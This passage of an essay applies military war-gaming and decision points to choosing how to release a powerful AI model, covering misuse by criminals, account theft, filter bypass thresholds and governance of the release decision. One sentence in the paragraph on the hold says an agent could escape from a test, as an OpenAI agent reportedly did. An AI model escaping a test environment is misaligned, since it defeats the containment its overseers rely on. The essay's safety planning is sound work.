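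In the public release, criminals open 40 accounts with stolen payment cards and divide an attack on a hospital into requests that each look harmless. After three days the company links the accounts through its monitoring and closes them. By then the criminals have working attack code, which they can use without the model, and they open new accounts through a reseller. Astra broke into a browser in little more than a day, so a developer that takes three days to spot an attack will often be too late. The planners could add identity checks, or switch off the riskiest functions for new accounts, and play the game again.

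In the staged release, the criminals can't easily open an account, so they steal the password of an employee of a vetted customer. The company notices strange requests at night and suspends the customer. The customer complains that it was halfway through repairing its own systems, and the sales team takes its side. The company restores access the same evening without finding the stolen password, so the criminals carry on. To prevent this, the company could give every user a physical security key and decide beforehand what a suspended customer must show to get back in.

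During the hold, no customer can misuse the model, but misusers can still act. In the third week a competitor releases a similar model, and criminals use it to find software flaws. The company responds by rushing its own list of flaws to the software makers, who publish fixes. The criminals work out the flaws from the fixes and attack organisations that are slow to update. The company's staff are also still using the model, so an agent could escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July.

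The value of the hold depends on what the testers do during it. Suppose 20 out of 100 models like this one have a serious hidden danger, and six more weeks of testing would reveal it in 12 of them. If the tests find nothing, this model is one of the remaining 88, of which 8 are dangerous, so the chance that it is dangerous has fallen from 20 per cent to about 9. If the company waits six weeks without testing, the chance is still 20 per cent.

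On these assumptions, the staged release looks best. It helps defenders before criminals have anything similar, and a mistake is easier to contain among 200 known customers than among the public. If the company can't supply the security keys in time, though, the vetting protects much less than it appears to, and the hold becomes the better choice.

### Decision points

Armies also use war games to identify decision points, the moments when the commander expects to have to make a choice, and the information that choice will require. In the bridge example, the commander might decide beforehand that the brigade will cross upstream if scouts report the bridge destroyed before the tanks reach the last ridge. The developer can write similar decision points for its model before the release.

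| If this happens | The company does this | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks pass without serious misuse, and outside testers fail to beat the filters in 200 hours of trying | Widens access to paying customers, without the riskiest functions | Chief executive, with the safety officer's written agreement |
| Someone steals a customer's account | Suspends that customer within an hour | Engineer on duty |
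| A way around the filters works in more than 5 of 100 attempts | Narrows access by switching off the affected functions for everyone | Engineer on duty |
| The model helps attack an outside system, and staff can't identify the user within 24 hours | Withdraws all outside access | Safety officer |
| A competitor releases a similar model during a hold | Reconsiders the staged release under the same safety criteria | Chief executive, with the safety officer's written agreement |

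In this design, one person can reduce access quickly, but two have to agree to increase it. The company can correct an unnecessary suspension the next day, whereas it can't take back attack code that criminals have already obtained.

The condition for widening access is weaker than it looks. If none of 200 customers loses control of an account in six weeks, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1.5 per cent. Among 10,000 customers, a 1.5 per cent rate would mean up to 150 stolen accounts in six weeks. The new customers may also be less careful than the vetted ones, so the company should widen access gradually and add decision points along the way.

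### What transfers to a release

Decision points are probably the part of military planning that transfers best to model approval. They take little effort to write, and they let people settle in advance some arguments they would otherwise have under pressure, such as the one over the suspended customer. They help much less when a model's weights are published.

War-gaming should also be useful for approving models, since it makes staff think beyond their first response. In the example, the company's first response to the misusers seemed reasonable in all three games and then failed. But the players can only try attacks they think of. Nobody seems to have tested whether war-gaming improves release decisions.

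Writing several real plans may be more useful for approving a model than for military planning. An experienced commander may gain little from comparing three plans, but nobody has released enough dangerous models to have reliable intuitions about releasing them. The options also differ in how easily the company can reverse them, which executives may overlook if they see only one option.

Soldiers know which commander chose the plan, while OpenAI's written procedure assigns the release decision to "leadership", which makes it harder to say who is responsible if a release goes wrong. Naming one person would help. A company can do that and still let others block the release, as the Pentagon does with weapons.

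Military discipline is poorly suited to decisions about releasing AI models. Officers are expected to carry out any lawful plan their commander chooses, even if they preferred another. A safety tester who still thinks a release is dangerous after approval should be free to keep objecting and to go to the board, because new evidence may prove the tester right in time for the company to withdraw the model.

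A company also has more reason than an army to limit the decision-maker's influence over the criteria, because AI executives often gain financially from a launch. A commander may hope for promotion but has no direct financial stake in choosing to attack. If executives also write the guidance and set the weights, as a commander does, they can tilt the criteria towards release before anyone has tested the model. The board or an independent committee should approve the criteria instead.

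#### Does planning favour action?

Critics could object that a planning method presumes action and so favours release. An army staff rejects any plan that doesn't accomplish the mission. If an AI company's staff start with the mission "launch the model by 1 March", they have to reject a six-week hold as unsuitable before comparing it with other options. War-gaming could make this worse, because people who have spent days repairing a release plan tend to become attached to it.

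A company can choose a neutral mission, such as deciding what access, if any, would keep the risk within its criteria. It can also require that the options include holding the release. The Pentagon's flow chart for autonomous weapons similarly has two possible outcomes, one of which is an instruction not to develop or field the system.

This answers the objection only if the hold is a serious plan. A hold described in one line as "delay launch" would be a decoy. Someone who thinks holding might be the right choice should write the plan, with a budget, a list of tests and the results that would end the hold.
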